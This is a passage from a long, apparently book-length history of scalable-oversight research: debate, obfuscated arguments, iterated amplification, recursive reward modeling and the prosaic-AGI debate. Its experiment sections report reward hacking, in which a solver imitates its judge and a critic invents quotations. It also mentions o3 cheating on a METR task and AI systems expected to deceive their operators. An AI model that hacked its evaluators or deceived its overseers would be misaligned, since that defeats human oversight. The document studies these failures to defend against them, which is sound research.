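Irving and colleagues worried mostly about the judge. People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may not be able to change the judge's mind. The researchers suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, training judges, and finding out which questions people judge badly.

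The judge may also have to settle points in a subject they don't understand. Suppose Alice says that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is on page 1,729, and Bob disagrees. The debate must narrow to a single inference that a layperson can check by its form, without knowing the technical terms. Alice can't move her objection, because she has committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this example uncomfortable, and they couldn't rule out that a clever agent might hide a flaw from both the judge and its opponent.

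Many real judgements combine a lot of weak evidence, but a debate follows one line of argument. A debater can summarize all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works if the pieces of evidence combine as simply as counts of primes do, but it may not work in general.

Training could also cycle. Once both agents are honest, they may forget how to expose lies, which would let one of them win for a while by lying. "AI safety via debate" also acknowledged that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. The paper considered rewarding both agents whenever both were honest, but without a definition of honesty, the agents could agree on the same lie. In the version it proposed, neither agent has to lie, because both can give the same answer or argue that the question is too hard to answer.

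### Testing the judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that researchers could study the judges before AI debaters existed by having people play both debaters and the judge. They expected debate to amplify whatever ability the judge has. A strong judge would get help noticing errors and biases, while a weak one would reward debaters who exploited them. They thought a threshold of ability might separate the two cases, but did not know which side of it people fall on.

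Irving and Askell wanted experiments to test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. An experiment with unpractised debaters could mislead, because people might learn to lie successfully with practice. The experimenters have to know the true answer while the judge doesn't, and the false answer has to be plausible. The judge also needs some facts to check, since nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that the judge never sees. Irving and Askell hoped to find "superjudges", comparable to the "superforecasters" whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to be much better than most people at predicting world events.

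The researchers' own trials showed how easily a debate can go wrong. In a debate about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had been present throughout picked the liar, because they had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. The researchers let a judge ask questions during the next debate. The cat-or-dog game also had a flaw, which favoured the honest player. A judge could ask each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for an honest player looking at the picture and hard for a human liar, though an AI liar might manage it.

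Irving and Askell said in OpenAI's announcement of the paper that the lab was starting this research and hiring social scientists. In *Writeup*, a progress report on the experiments that followed, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described their aim as getting correct answers from experts when the evaluator is not an expert.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. At first the dishonest debaters won with familiar tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the researchers' remedy was to save a copy of the agent when it made the statement, so that the opponent could question the copy about its meaning. The copy wouldn't know what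 had happened later in the debate, so it couldn't adjust its answer to fit.

They found no remedy for another tactic, which they called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps in it, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. An honest argument can also be long and complicated, and a dishonest opponent can raise the same complaint about it, so the two situations look almost identical to the judge.

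The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that it has none below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without learning something about where the factors are. Answering the same question for new values of X would eventually factor the number.

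In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half to dispute because the 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only what those debaters can verify with it. For example, if one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, checking 20 steps at random finds the error only 2 per cent of the time.

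Barnes and Christiano did not think that RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They worried more about the physics questions, because for every one they had studied, they could build a dishonest argument that they couldn't tell from an honest one. Honest arguments were also hard to judge. In one example, less than half of the argument already ran to about 30 steps, and the two sides' probabilities for the simplest claims differed by at most 4 percentage points. A judge would often have needed to be 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

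They thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification, the related OpenAI method that trains a model by splitting questions into easier ones.

### Newer rules and a safety case

Later theory has tried to remove the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, presents rules under which an honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with far more.

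*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals directly with hidden flaws. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true instead of having to pick out the false one. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that part. In the RSA example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of around a half, low enough that together they no longer support her conclusion. Alice could beat those estimates only if she knew where the flaw was. The protocol's guarantee depends on assumptions, including that small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a theory paper from October 2026, describes this protocol as progress on obfuscated arguments.

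The UK AI Security Institute has explored how developers might use debate to argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concludes that its own argument is "not strong with current techniques". According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the argument requires that debate supplies a trustworthy reward, that training explores enough and settles on good play, and that obfuscated arguments don't defeat it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in older safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards.

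### Experiments with model judges

Most early experiments after OpenAI's asked judges questions about long passages they couldn't see in full. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A year later Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which an adviser argues for one answer without an opponent. Debate did better when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

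In 2024 Khan and colleagues got positive results with language models debating about a text hidden from the judge, and debaters selected for persuasiveness helped the judge more. Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind then tested models on subjects such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see all the material, and found smaller and less consistent gains. Elasky and colleagues infer that part of the benefit of debate had come from showing the judge hidden evidence, rather than from helping the judge check reasoning.

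A 2026 experiment tested this with five pairs of models, in which a stronger model solved programming or logic problems and a weaker one judged the answers. The judge's score was an average of how well it identified correct answers and how well it identified incorrect ones. Adding a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer, raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. This pattern is plausible but not established, because the experiment covered only five pairs.

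Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is awkward for the 2018 theory, in which debate gets its power from long exchanges.

In these experiments, the debates helped a judge evaluate answers, but the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate for training, as the 2018 paper had proposed. A Gemini model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller Gemini model judged the solutions. In the baseline, the solver's reward came from the judge alone. In debate, a copy of the solver wrote a critique and earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

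Without a critic, the solver learned to hack the judge by writing comments that imitated it. About 90 per cent of its solutions did this 30 per cent of the way through training, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the baseline and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues thought this small gain over the baseline mattered less than the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

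In early trials, the critic's critiques also got longer and longer, and the judge sided with it almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They wrote that without such restrictions, debate training would probably lead the critic to hack the judge. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. In that setup, a rebuttal by the solver helped, unlike in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

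In some runs the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it earned reward only when the judge rejected them. This game lacked a safeguard from the 2018 proposal, which let both agents defend the same answer so that neither had to lie.

### Experiments with human judges

Two studies from October 2026 tested people as judges of debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on little-known scientific and technical topics, with 507 participants in total. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

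Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a separate group, where a single adviser argued for one side, accuracy stayed roughly the same (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after). Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, an ability Irving and colleagues had doubted in 2018. But judges were still wrong about four times in ten after a debate, and guessing would have given 50 per cent accuracy.

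Majority voting, which the 2018 paper had suggested, did better. When the researchers combined people's answers after the debate and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65.3 per cent of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Participants who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the sample.

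Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. With debate, GPT-5.2's score rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while the score of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily presentation sways a human judge. Each of 369 people read one debate between AI agents about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers slanted how one side argued without changing the evidence in the story. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The slanted side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others, so the shift cannot be explained by that side being right.

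Liu and colleagues used four kinds of slant, and none had a statistically significant effect by itself. They kept only debates in which the slant had already swayed at least one of six model judges, so a randomly chosen slant would probably have had less effect. Training an agent to win debates would similarly select for persuasive slants, but over many more attempts.

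## Can hard questions be supervised by splitting them into easy ones?

Iterated amplification was OpenAI's other proposal for questions that people can't judge unaided. A person splits a hard question into parts, the current model answers them, and the person combines those answers into an answer to the whole question. The model then learns to give that answer by itself, which makes it a more useful helper on the next, harder question. Unlike a debating agent, which can gain by slanting its arguments, the model isn't trained to win a contest.

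*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks such as designing a city's transit system. One person can't do this well or reliably tell which of two proposed designs is better. Ten years of operation might show which is better, but that feedback would come too slowly to train a model.

According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the method assumes that a person can identify the smaller pieces that make up a task and can do the smallest ones unaided. Someone defending a computer network, for example, could split the work into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. After enough splitting, a piece might be deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

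### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues called the person H and the model X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and asks X a subquestion that would help. After seeing the answer, H asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions H answers the original question. The program records every step.
2. A second model, H′, trains on these records to predict what H does, both the subquestions and the final answers.
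3. H′ takes the person's place and works through many new questions with X's help. The program stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on the stored pairs, so that it learns to give the final answer directly.

H′ is meant to save human time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. But H has to keep providing examples after the first batch, because X's answers change as X improves, and H′ has to predict what a person would do with the new ones.

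At first X answers at random, so H gets no help and can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, X learns the answers to these, and so on. At every stage H and X together do a little better than X alone, so X always has something to learn from.

### Eight steps of a permutation

One of OpenAI's test tasks illustrates the loop. A permutation sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, and never sends two items to the same place. Suppose a permutation sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1. The task is to find where 1 ends up after eight steps.

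H can look up single steps and knows that eight steps are four steps done twice:

| Question | First half | Second half | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps from 1 | 1 goes to 3 | 3 goes to 5 | 5 |
| Four steps from 1 | Two steps from 1 lead to 5 | Two steps from 5 lead to 4 | 4 |
| Eight steps from 1 | Four steps from 1 lead to 4 | Four steps from 4 lead to 2 | 2 |

Early in training, H answers two-step questions by looking up both steps, and X learns to answer them directly. H can then answer a four-step question by asking X two two-step questions. Once X has learned to answer four-step questions too, H can answer the eight-step question by asking X two subquestions, without ever following the whole path.

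The trained model, X, is free to solve the problem without splitting the steps in half. For example, this permutation returns every item to its starting place after five steps, so eight steps lead to the same place as three, and X might learn to use that. Christiano and colleagues thought this freedom mattered because solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

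### AlphaZero without a score

The loop closely resembles Expert Iteration, the kind of training that produced AlphaZero. In AlphaZero, a network suggests moves, a search program uses the network to look many moves ahead, and the network trains to suggest the moves the search chose. A better network improves the search, and the cycle repeats. In amplification, a person working with copies of X takes the place of the search.

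Unlike AlphaZero, whose search can use the game's result, amplification has no outside reward. Only the way the person splits questions and combines the answers defines a good answer. In the transit example, copies of X might estimate the cost of each design and how well it serves different neighbourhoods, and the person would decide how much each consideration counts. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn these value judgements while learning to do the task.

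### Five toy tasks

In OpenAI's experiments, a hand-written program, not a person, played the role of H in five puzzles. The last column of the table shows how many times the researchers had to call this program during training.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 steps? | Take half the steps, twice | 7,000 |
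| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that other variables define? | Find the values of those variables | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total of all entries that match a pattern such as 0??1??, where ? can be 0 or 1? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the totals | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
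| Shortest path | How far is one point in a network from another? | Find the first point on the path and ask how far remains | 24,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained models directly on the correct answers. The amplified models learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly. They also needed about twice as much computation per question, since H′ and X had to work out each answer together before X could train on it. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only thousands of examples of how to split a question.

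These results show that the loop can be stable even though X learns from answers that depend on X. But Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The program always split questions correctly and always got a correct answer when it looked up a basic fact. The puzzles also came with a set of questions covering every subquestion X would face. For a realistic task, a designer would have to build that set, and X would probably be unreliable on any kind of subquestion the set left out.

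### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised Christiano's approach at length in 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky doubted that many modest thinkers working together could match a brilliant one. He imagined copies of an agent that each work for one day, long enough to get from arithmetic to algebra. He didn't see how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no everyday analogy. He argued that if they managed it by passing notes according to some procedure, none of them would understand the result, so their good intentions would have no influence on what the whole system did.

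Christiano answered that systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures, and that he wanted to combine weak agents in ways that made them more capable without adding such pressures. He wasn't relying on a general rule that good parts make a good whole, and he agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful optimisation together. He thought the real disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be split up, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

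Yudkowsky also worried about the missing score. If a Go-playing network chooses slightly better moves when it runs for longer, training a successor to predict those moves will help for a while. But if the original stops improving at some point, nothing outside the system will detect that. Christiano accepted that amplification can't beat a person who thinks for as long as they like, but he believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

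They also disagreed about imitation. Yudkowsky thought copying people exactly would avoid many dangers of reinforcement learning, because an exact copy of a decent person is also decent. But he expected that only a dangerously capable system could copy a person exactly, and an inexact copy might have harmful traits that nobody notices. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible. He planned to have the stronger combination of person and copies inspect each new model and search for situations in which it would behave badly. He conceded that if either proved impossible, his approach was probably doomed.

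Christiano and colleagues made a more modest case for splitting tasks, in which the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do 10 per cent better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so a task that can't be done in parallel may still be suitable. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which the copies don't have.

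This argument covers a single round of improvement, but the method needs the gains to continue. According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), a model with unlimited training would behave like an enormous tree of people, each able to consult others. It would be only as safe as the people in the tree, and if some hard problems require a flash of insight that such a tree can't reproduce, the model couldn't solve them.

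### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a nonprofit research laboratory, tested whether people can divide thinking in this way. In factored cognition, as Ought called it, a group does complex intellectual work while each member sees only a small part of it. In one project listed in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, people collaborated on programming puzzles. Ought (2018) described two web applications for such experiments. Mosaic required people to split questions into subquestions, while Relay let them decide how to divide the work.

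The most informative results come from an experiment that Ought (2020) ran on 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, a judge usually reads the whole exchange instead.

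Judges who saw only the claims could not tell true from false. Single-step evaluation did better. With the full arguments, the researchers accepted 10 of the 24 true claims in the analysis and one of the 25 false ones, so 69 per cent of the verdicts were correct. But they chose the pass mark after seeing the judgements, picking the one that worked best. With a more ordinary pass mark, 59 per cent were correct. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the extra layer of subclaims made no clear difference.

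Many of the errors came from missing context. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on their maturity. Other parts of the review made it clear that they were older, but no short quotation did. In another case, a whole paragraph conveyed that a film was good, but no single sentence did. A larger tree of claims might have captured this, as Ought hoped, but the experiment did not test one. It used very small trees and untrained judges, so the result is weak evidence against amplification. It does show that people can lose the meaning of a text by cutting it up, even when the text is only a page long and much simpler than a transit system.

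### Recursive reward modeling and the build-up of errors

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed DeepMind's version of the same idea a month after OpenAI's paper. In recursive reward modeling, a person trains one agent with a reward model, then uses that agent to help judge a more capable one, and so on. The paper's example was an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Judging each draft would mean reading a whole book, so helper agents summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. The method splits up the judging but not the writing. The person has to think of every aspect that matters, because the writing agent may do anything with one that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues regarded the method as iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of imitation.

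They left open whether the mistakes of one agent would cause bigger mistakes in the next. If an answer depends on 32 steps and each is right 99 per cent of the time, all of them will be right only about 72 per cent of the time. EleutherAI, an open research group, saw this pattern when a language model evaluated nested arithmetic expressions. The model made more mistakes as the nesting grew deeper, and a single wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong.

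In OpenAI's toy tasks, accuracy was also slightly lower at each level than at the level below. The drop stayed small because X had time to learn to answer the easy questions almost perfectly before it needed those answers for harder ones. Real tasks may not have easy questions with near-perfect answers. Leike and colleagues suggested training agents to look for one another's mistakes, so that errors would shrink from one stage to the next. If errors did shrink, each aligned agent could help align its successor, as in a proof by induction.

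### Summarising a book in pieces

OpenAI's alignment team, which Leike and Christiano then managed, tried splitting on a realistic task, summarising whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to do this. A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. It also saw its summaries of earlier sections, to help it follow the story.

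Labelers wrote example summaries and then compared pairs of summaries written by the model. They judged each summary only against the text it directly summarized, which was either a section of the book or a set of shorter summaries. This meant they didn't have to read the whole book, which would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive. The model was then trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, as in the 2017 work.

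The researchers tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, and paid people to read the books. Readers gave just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, and over 15 per cent 5 out of 7. They gave some summaries written by people the same scores. On average, the model did significantly worse than people, and its summaries often read like lists of events.

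Training on the whole tree of summaries worked no better than training on the first part of each book, and Wu and colleagues found that errors in lower-level summaries accumulated in higher-level ones. The model also missed context. When someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asked for the heroine's hand for a dance, it reported a marriage proposal. A summary may drop a clue in a detective story because it looks unimportant until the last chapter. A slow build-up of love or resentment may be too faint in any one chapter to be included in its summary.

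This was the first use of amplification's central idea on a difficult, realistic task, but it left out much of the 2018 method. A fixed program did the splitting, so nobody had to work out how to divide an open-ended question. The model also never learned to summarise a book in one go, partly because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens. Newer models can take in a whole novel at once, which removes one reason for splitting, but labelers still don't have time to read one.

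### Splitting tasks for oversight in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat splitting as a basic tool for scalable oversight, though mostly in simpler forms than the 2018 loop. One is the process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the result. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a supervisor can check a single step. Open-ended work by AI agents often lacks steps that can be checked this way. Steps were likewise easier to check in OpenAI's permutation tasks than in Ought's film-review tasks.

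Subtasks can also be divided between people and models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a model that does the subtasks it is confident about and passes the uncertain ones to a person. Ought's main difficulty remains. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that subtasks can lose their context, and lists as an open problem which tasks people can usefully split.

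Combining the answers may be harder still. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research and assemble the evidence that the next model is safe. As an invented example, suppose three tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they tend to miss the same models, it could be one time in ten. Someone could therefore combine three correctly reported results and still reach a badly wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues think that neither debate nor recursive reward modeling has a good solution to this.

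For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the supervision among experts in different fields. No single expert can confirm the right answer, but each can rule out wrong ones in their own field. A heart specialist, for example, might say only that a patient's illness is not a heart condition. The model trains on these rejections. No one has to reassemble an answer from parts, but a rejection gives the model less information than confirmation of the correct answer would.

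## Why did the team bet on language models?

Debate and amplification both need a model that can discuss a question in words. OpenAI had no such model in 2018, so the safety team set out to get one. Christiano thought developers might build advanced AI with existing methods, so safety researchers could start work at once. He and Irving also thought language was the most important place to start.

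### Aligning AI built from known methods

In November 2016, shortly before joining OpenAI full-time, Christiano described a possibility he called "prosaic AGI", a machine that can do what people do, built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought a superhuman version would most likely learn by reinforcement learning. But nobody knew how to use it to make a system carry out people's wishes instead of maximising something easy to calculate.

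Christiano's example was an organisation that runs itself, using an AI system trained to maximise its profit. It might make cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it might also find that manipulation, extortion and influence over government policy are profitable. Its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its computers and its reward. Christiano saw no ready way to make such organisations serve anybody if they became much more powerful than their owners and the police.

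Developers could agree not to let powerful systems act on their own. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and he thought even a few defectors might quickly overtake everyone else.

Researchers could already write a program that might become a superhuman agent, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment. They could not yet write one for any of the alignment proposals, and Christiano doubted that they would learn how from having the AI to study. He thought that if prosaic AGI arrived the next day, things would probably turn out all right, but the chance of a very bad outcome would be unreasonably high.

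He also thought researchers would lose little by starting before they knew the details. If the right approach depends on which of several designs developers use, and the most likely design has a 25 per cent chance, researchers who work on that one now have a one in four chance of being right. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make their work at most four times as productive. In general, the gain is at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design.

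Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 per cent, and argued that it deserved more attention than this figure suggests. Early alignment work matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, and AI that arrives soon is more likely to come from known methods. He guessed that an hour of work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI came within 15 years. Some invented numbers show the effect:

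| | AI within 15 years | AI later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that it is prosaic | 50% | 10% |
| Value of an hour's work now | 10 | 1 |

The overall chance of prosaic AGI is 10 + 8 = 18 per cent, but prosaic AGI accounts for 39 per cent of the value of the work because the early cases count for so much more.

Christiano thought the work could be useful even if AGI were built another way, because he expected any kind of AGI to have important similarities with the prosaic kind. He also believed researchers make more progress when they have a concrete model to study. He thought the main way the work could prove unnecessary was if alignment turned out to be very easy, in which case researchers should be able to solve it quickly and move on.

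### Keeping up with unaligned systems

An aligned system that was much weaker or more expensive than an unaligned one would lose out, just as a deliberately restricted system would. So Christiano wanted a recipe that could turn the products of any AI research programme, such as its hardware, network designs and training algorithms, into an aligned system. That system had to be able to compete with whatever the programme would otherwise have built.

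He hoped the extra work of alignment would grow more slowly than the project itself. Suppose a project takes 100 researcher-years and aligning it takes another 10. If the project grows to 10,000 researcher-years and alignment grows only to 100, the extra work falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and few developers would have much reason to skip it. If alignment always adds 10 per cent, developers will still be tempted to skip it.

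Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often debated Christiano's plans with him, doubted that this was possible. He argued that an AI system serving complicated human values is itself more complicated than one with a simple goal, so it takes more resources to design, maintain and secure. It might also have to wait while people slowly settled difficult questions, such as how it could safely improve itself, and unaligned systems would not have this delay. Christiano regarded such decisions as a separate problem, and expected that simple arrangements would capture most of what was at stake.

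Dai also pointed out that having a recipe for technique A and a recipe for technique B might not give you one for the two combined. Christiano planned to deal with A, then B, then the combination, starting with the techniques developers seemed likely to use. He expected the task to be demonstrably hopeless for some programmes. He thought showing this would still be useful, because he could then persuade people to treat those programmes with care.

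Christiano was already worried about algorithms that build a model of a person and then search for the output the model rates highest, such as the translation a simulated reader would like best. He said they might be an insurmountable obstacle, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible. RLHF has much the same structure, with the reward model in place of the simulated reader.

Since then, RLHF has easily met the requirement for chatbots, because it adds little to the cost of pretraining and makes the product better. Methods for supervising systems on harder questions have not yet met it. In OpenAI's amplification experiments, the extra computation was about as large as the original amount. Christiano hoped to avoid this kind of overhead, which grows in proportion to the project.

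### What "aligned" means

In April 2018, Christiano defined an AI system A as aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared A to a human assistant who is doing their best for an employer but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. If the assistant buys apples because they think H likes apples, when H prefers oranges, Christiano would still call the assistant aligned, because they were trying to get what H wanted.

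By this definition, a system that learns more becomes a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Christiano had earlier called the problem "AI control", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and changed the name after others objected. He admitted that the definition was very imprecise, because it isn't clear what it means for a machine to try to do something. We can't infer what a machine is trying to do from the goal that its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but that doesn't mean people are trying to have as many children as possible.

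Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked that under this definition developers could aim for a system with good motives and then make it more competent, instead of first specifying exactly what it should do. A well-meaning system might still make mistakes, but Shah thought it much less likely to cause human extinction.

Dai objected that the division obscured important problems, such as how to help people work out their own values and how to protect those values from manipulation by other AI systems. Both would count as problems of competence and so sound less urgent. Christiano conceded that nobody should use a definition to decide which research matters most, but he still wanted to discuss the problems separately and compare their importance openly.

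The definition also helps explain why he was willing to work with imperfect feedback. To count as aligned, a system trained on human judgements should be trying to find out what its operator wants, and should ask when asking is worth the trouble. It doesn't need a complete list of human values.

### The case for understanding intelligence first

Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, wrote an account of the disagreement and checked her summary of MIRI's reasoning with its director, Nate Soares.

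Both sides expected a powerful system found by blind search to have goals quite unlike human ones, to seek resources, and to deceive its operators. They also expected that fixing one failure at a time would only lead to others.

MIRI's researchers concluded that people should first understand intelligence well enough to design it. Taylor gave the example of minimax, an algorithm for games such as chess, which looks ahead assuming that each player will make their best move. A person can follow the same steps, if slowly, so researchers know why a minimax program chooses its moves. They want to be able to explain a general intelligence in the same way.

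A trained neural network doesn't provide such an explanation. If one learns to predict which mathematical statements are true, people still don't know how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about mathematics, because the answer, if there is one, is hidden in the network's weights. MIRI's researchers thought it would be odd to call a system aligned without explaining why it behaves as it does. They also feared that a search for systems that do well on small tasks might find one that reasons well about everything but has goals of its own.

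Christiano replied that to prove nobody can align prosaic AGI, a critic has to rule out every possible method, and he thought the existing arguments fell far short of that. If the critics were right, proof would still be extremely valuable, since it might persuade AI researchers to slow down or change their approach. In any case, he argued, safety researchers were a small part of the field and couldn't expect to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else, so they would do better to redirect whatever worked. If gradually adjusting a network's weights produces competence, for example, they should look for a way to make the same adjustments produce alignment too.

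He also suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, with no simple theory to discover. He took the success of deep learning as evidence that systems usually do better by learning rules of reasoning than by following rules people write. By 2023 he was more confident. The view that bigger networks would never give true intelligence, he wrote, "seems like it's taking a beating every year".

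Developments up to 2026 support Christiano's prediction about how developers would build powerful AI. The leading systems are still neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and then with reinforcement learning, and no one has built a competing system from a theory of intelligence. People still disagree about whether this approach will lead to AGI. But safety researchers who had waited for a different kind of AI would have had no part in shaping these systems.

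The evidence on whether such systems can be aligned is much less clear. Researchers can't reliably read a model's goals from its weights, as MIRI's researchers had warned. OpenAI's o3 model cheated on one of METR's tasks even though, when asked, it could identify its plan as contrary to the user's intention. By Christiano's definition, this is a failure of alignment rather than of knowledge. Training on human and automatic feedback has not solved the problem, though this failure doesn't show that it is unsolvable.

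### Why text and not games

After the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, Christiano planned to apply its method to language models by the middle of 2018 and to have a first version of amplification running on them around the end of that year. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who went on to build the first GPT models, helped him make a prototype. They used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, because the Transformer design behind GPT was not yet out. The results didn't look promising enough to scale up.

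Irving, whose larger team took up the work in 2018, was more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important thing to study. Christiano later said that both his deadlines had been too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. The team published its first results in September 2019, and the book summaries, which drew on amplification, came out in 2021.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues explained the team's reasons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), writing that "complex information about values is often expressed in natural language" and that learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe in the real world. For example, people could teach Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do a backflip by choosing between videos, but they couldn't teach it honesty that way because it couldn't say anything. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning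 GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) described the aim as moving safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans", and gave "don't lie" as an example of a rule that reward learning for language could represent.

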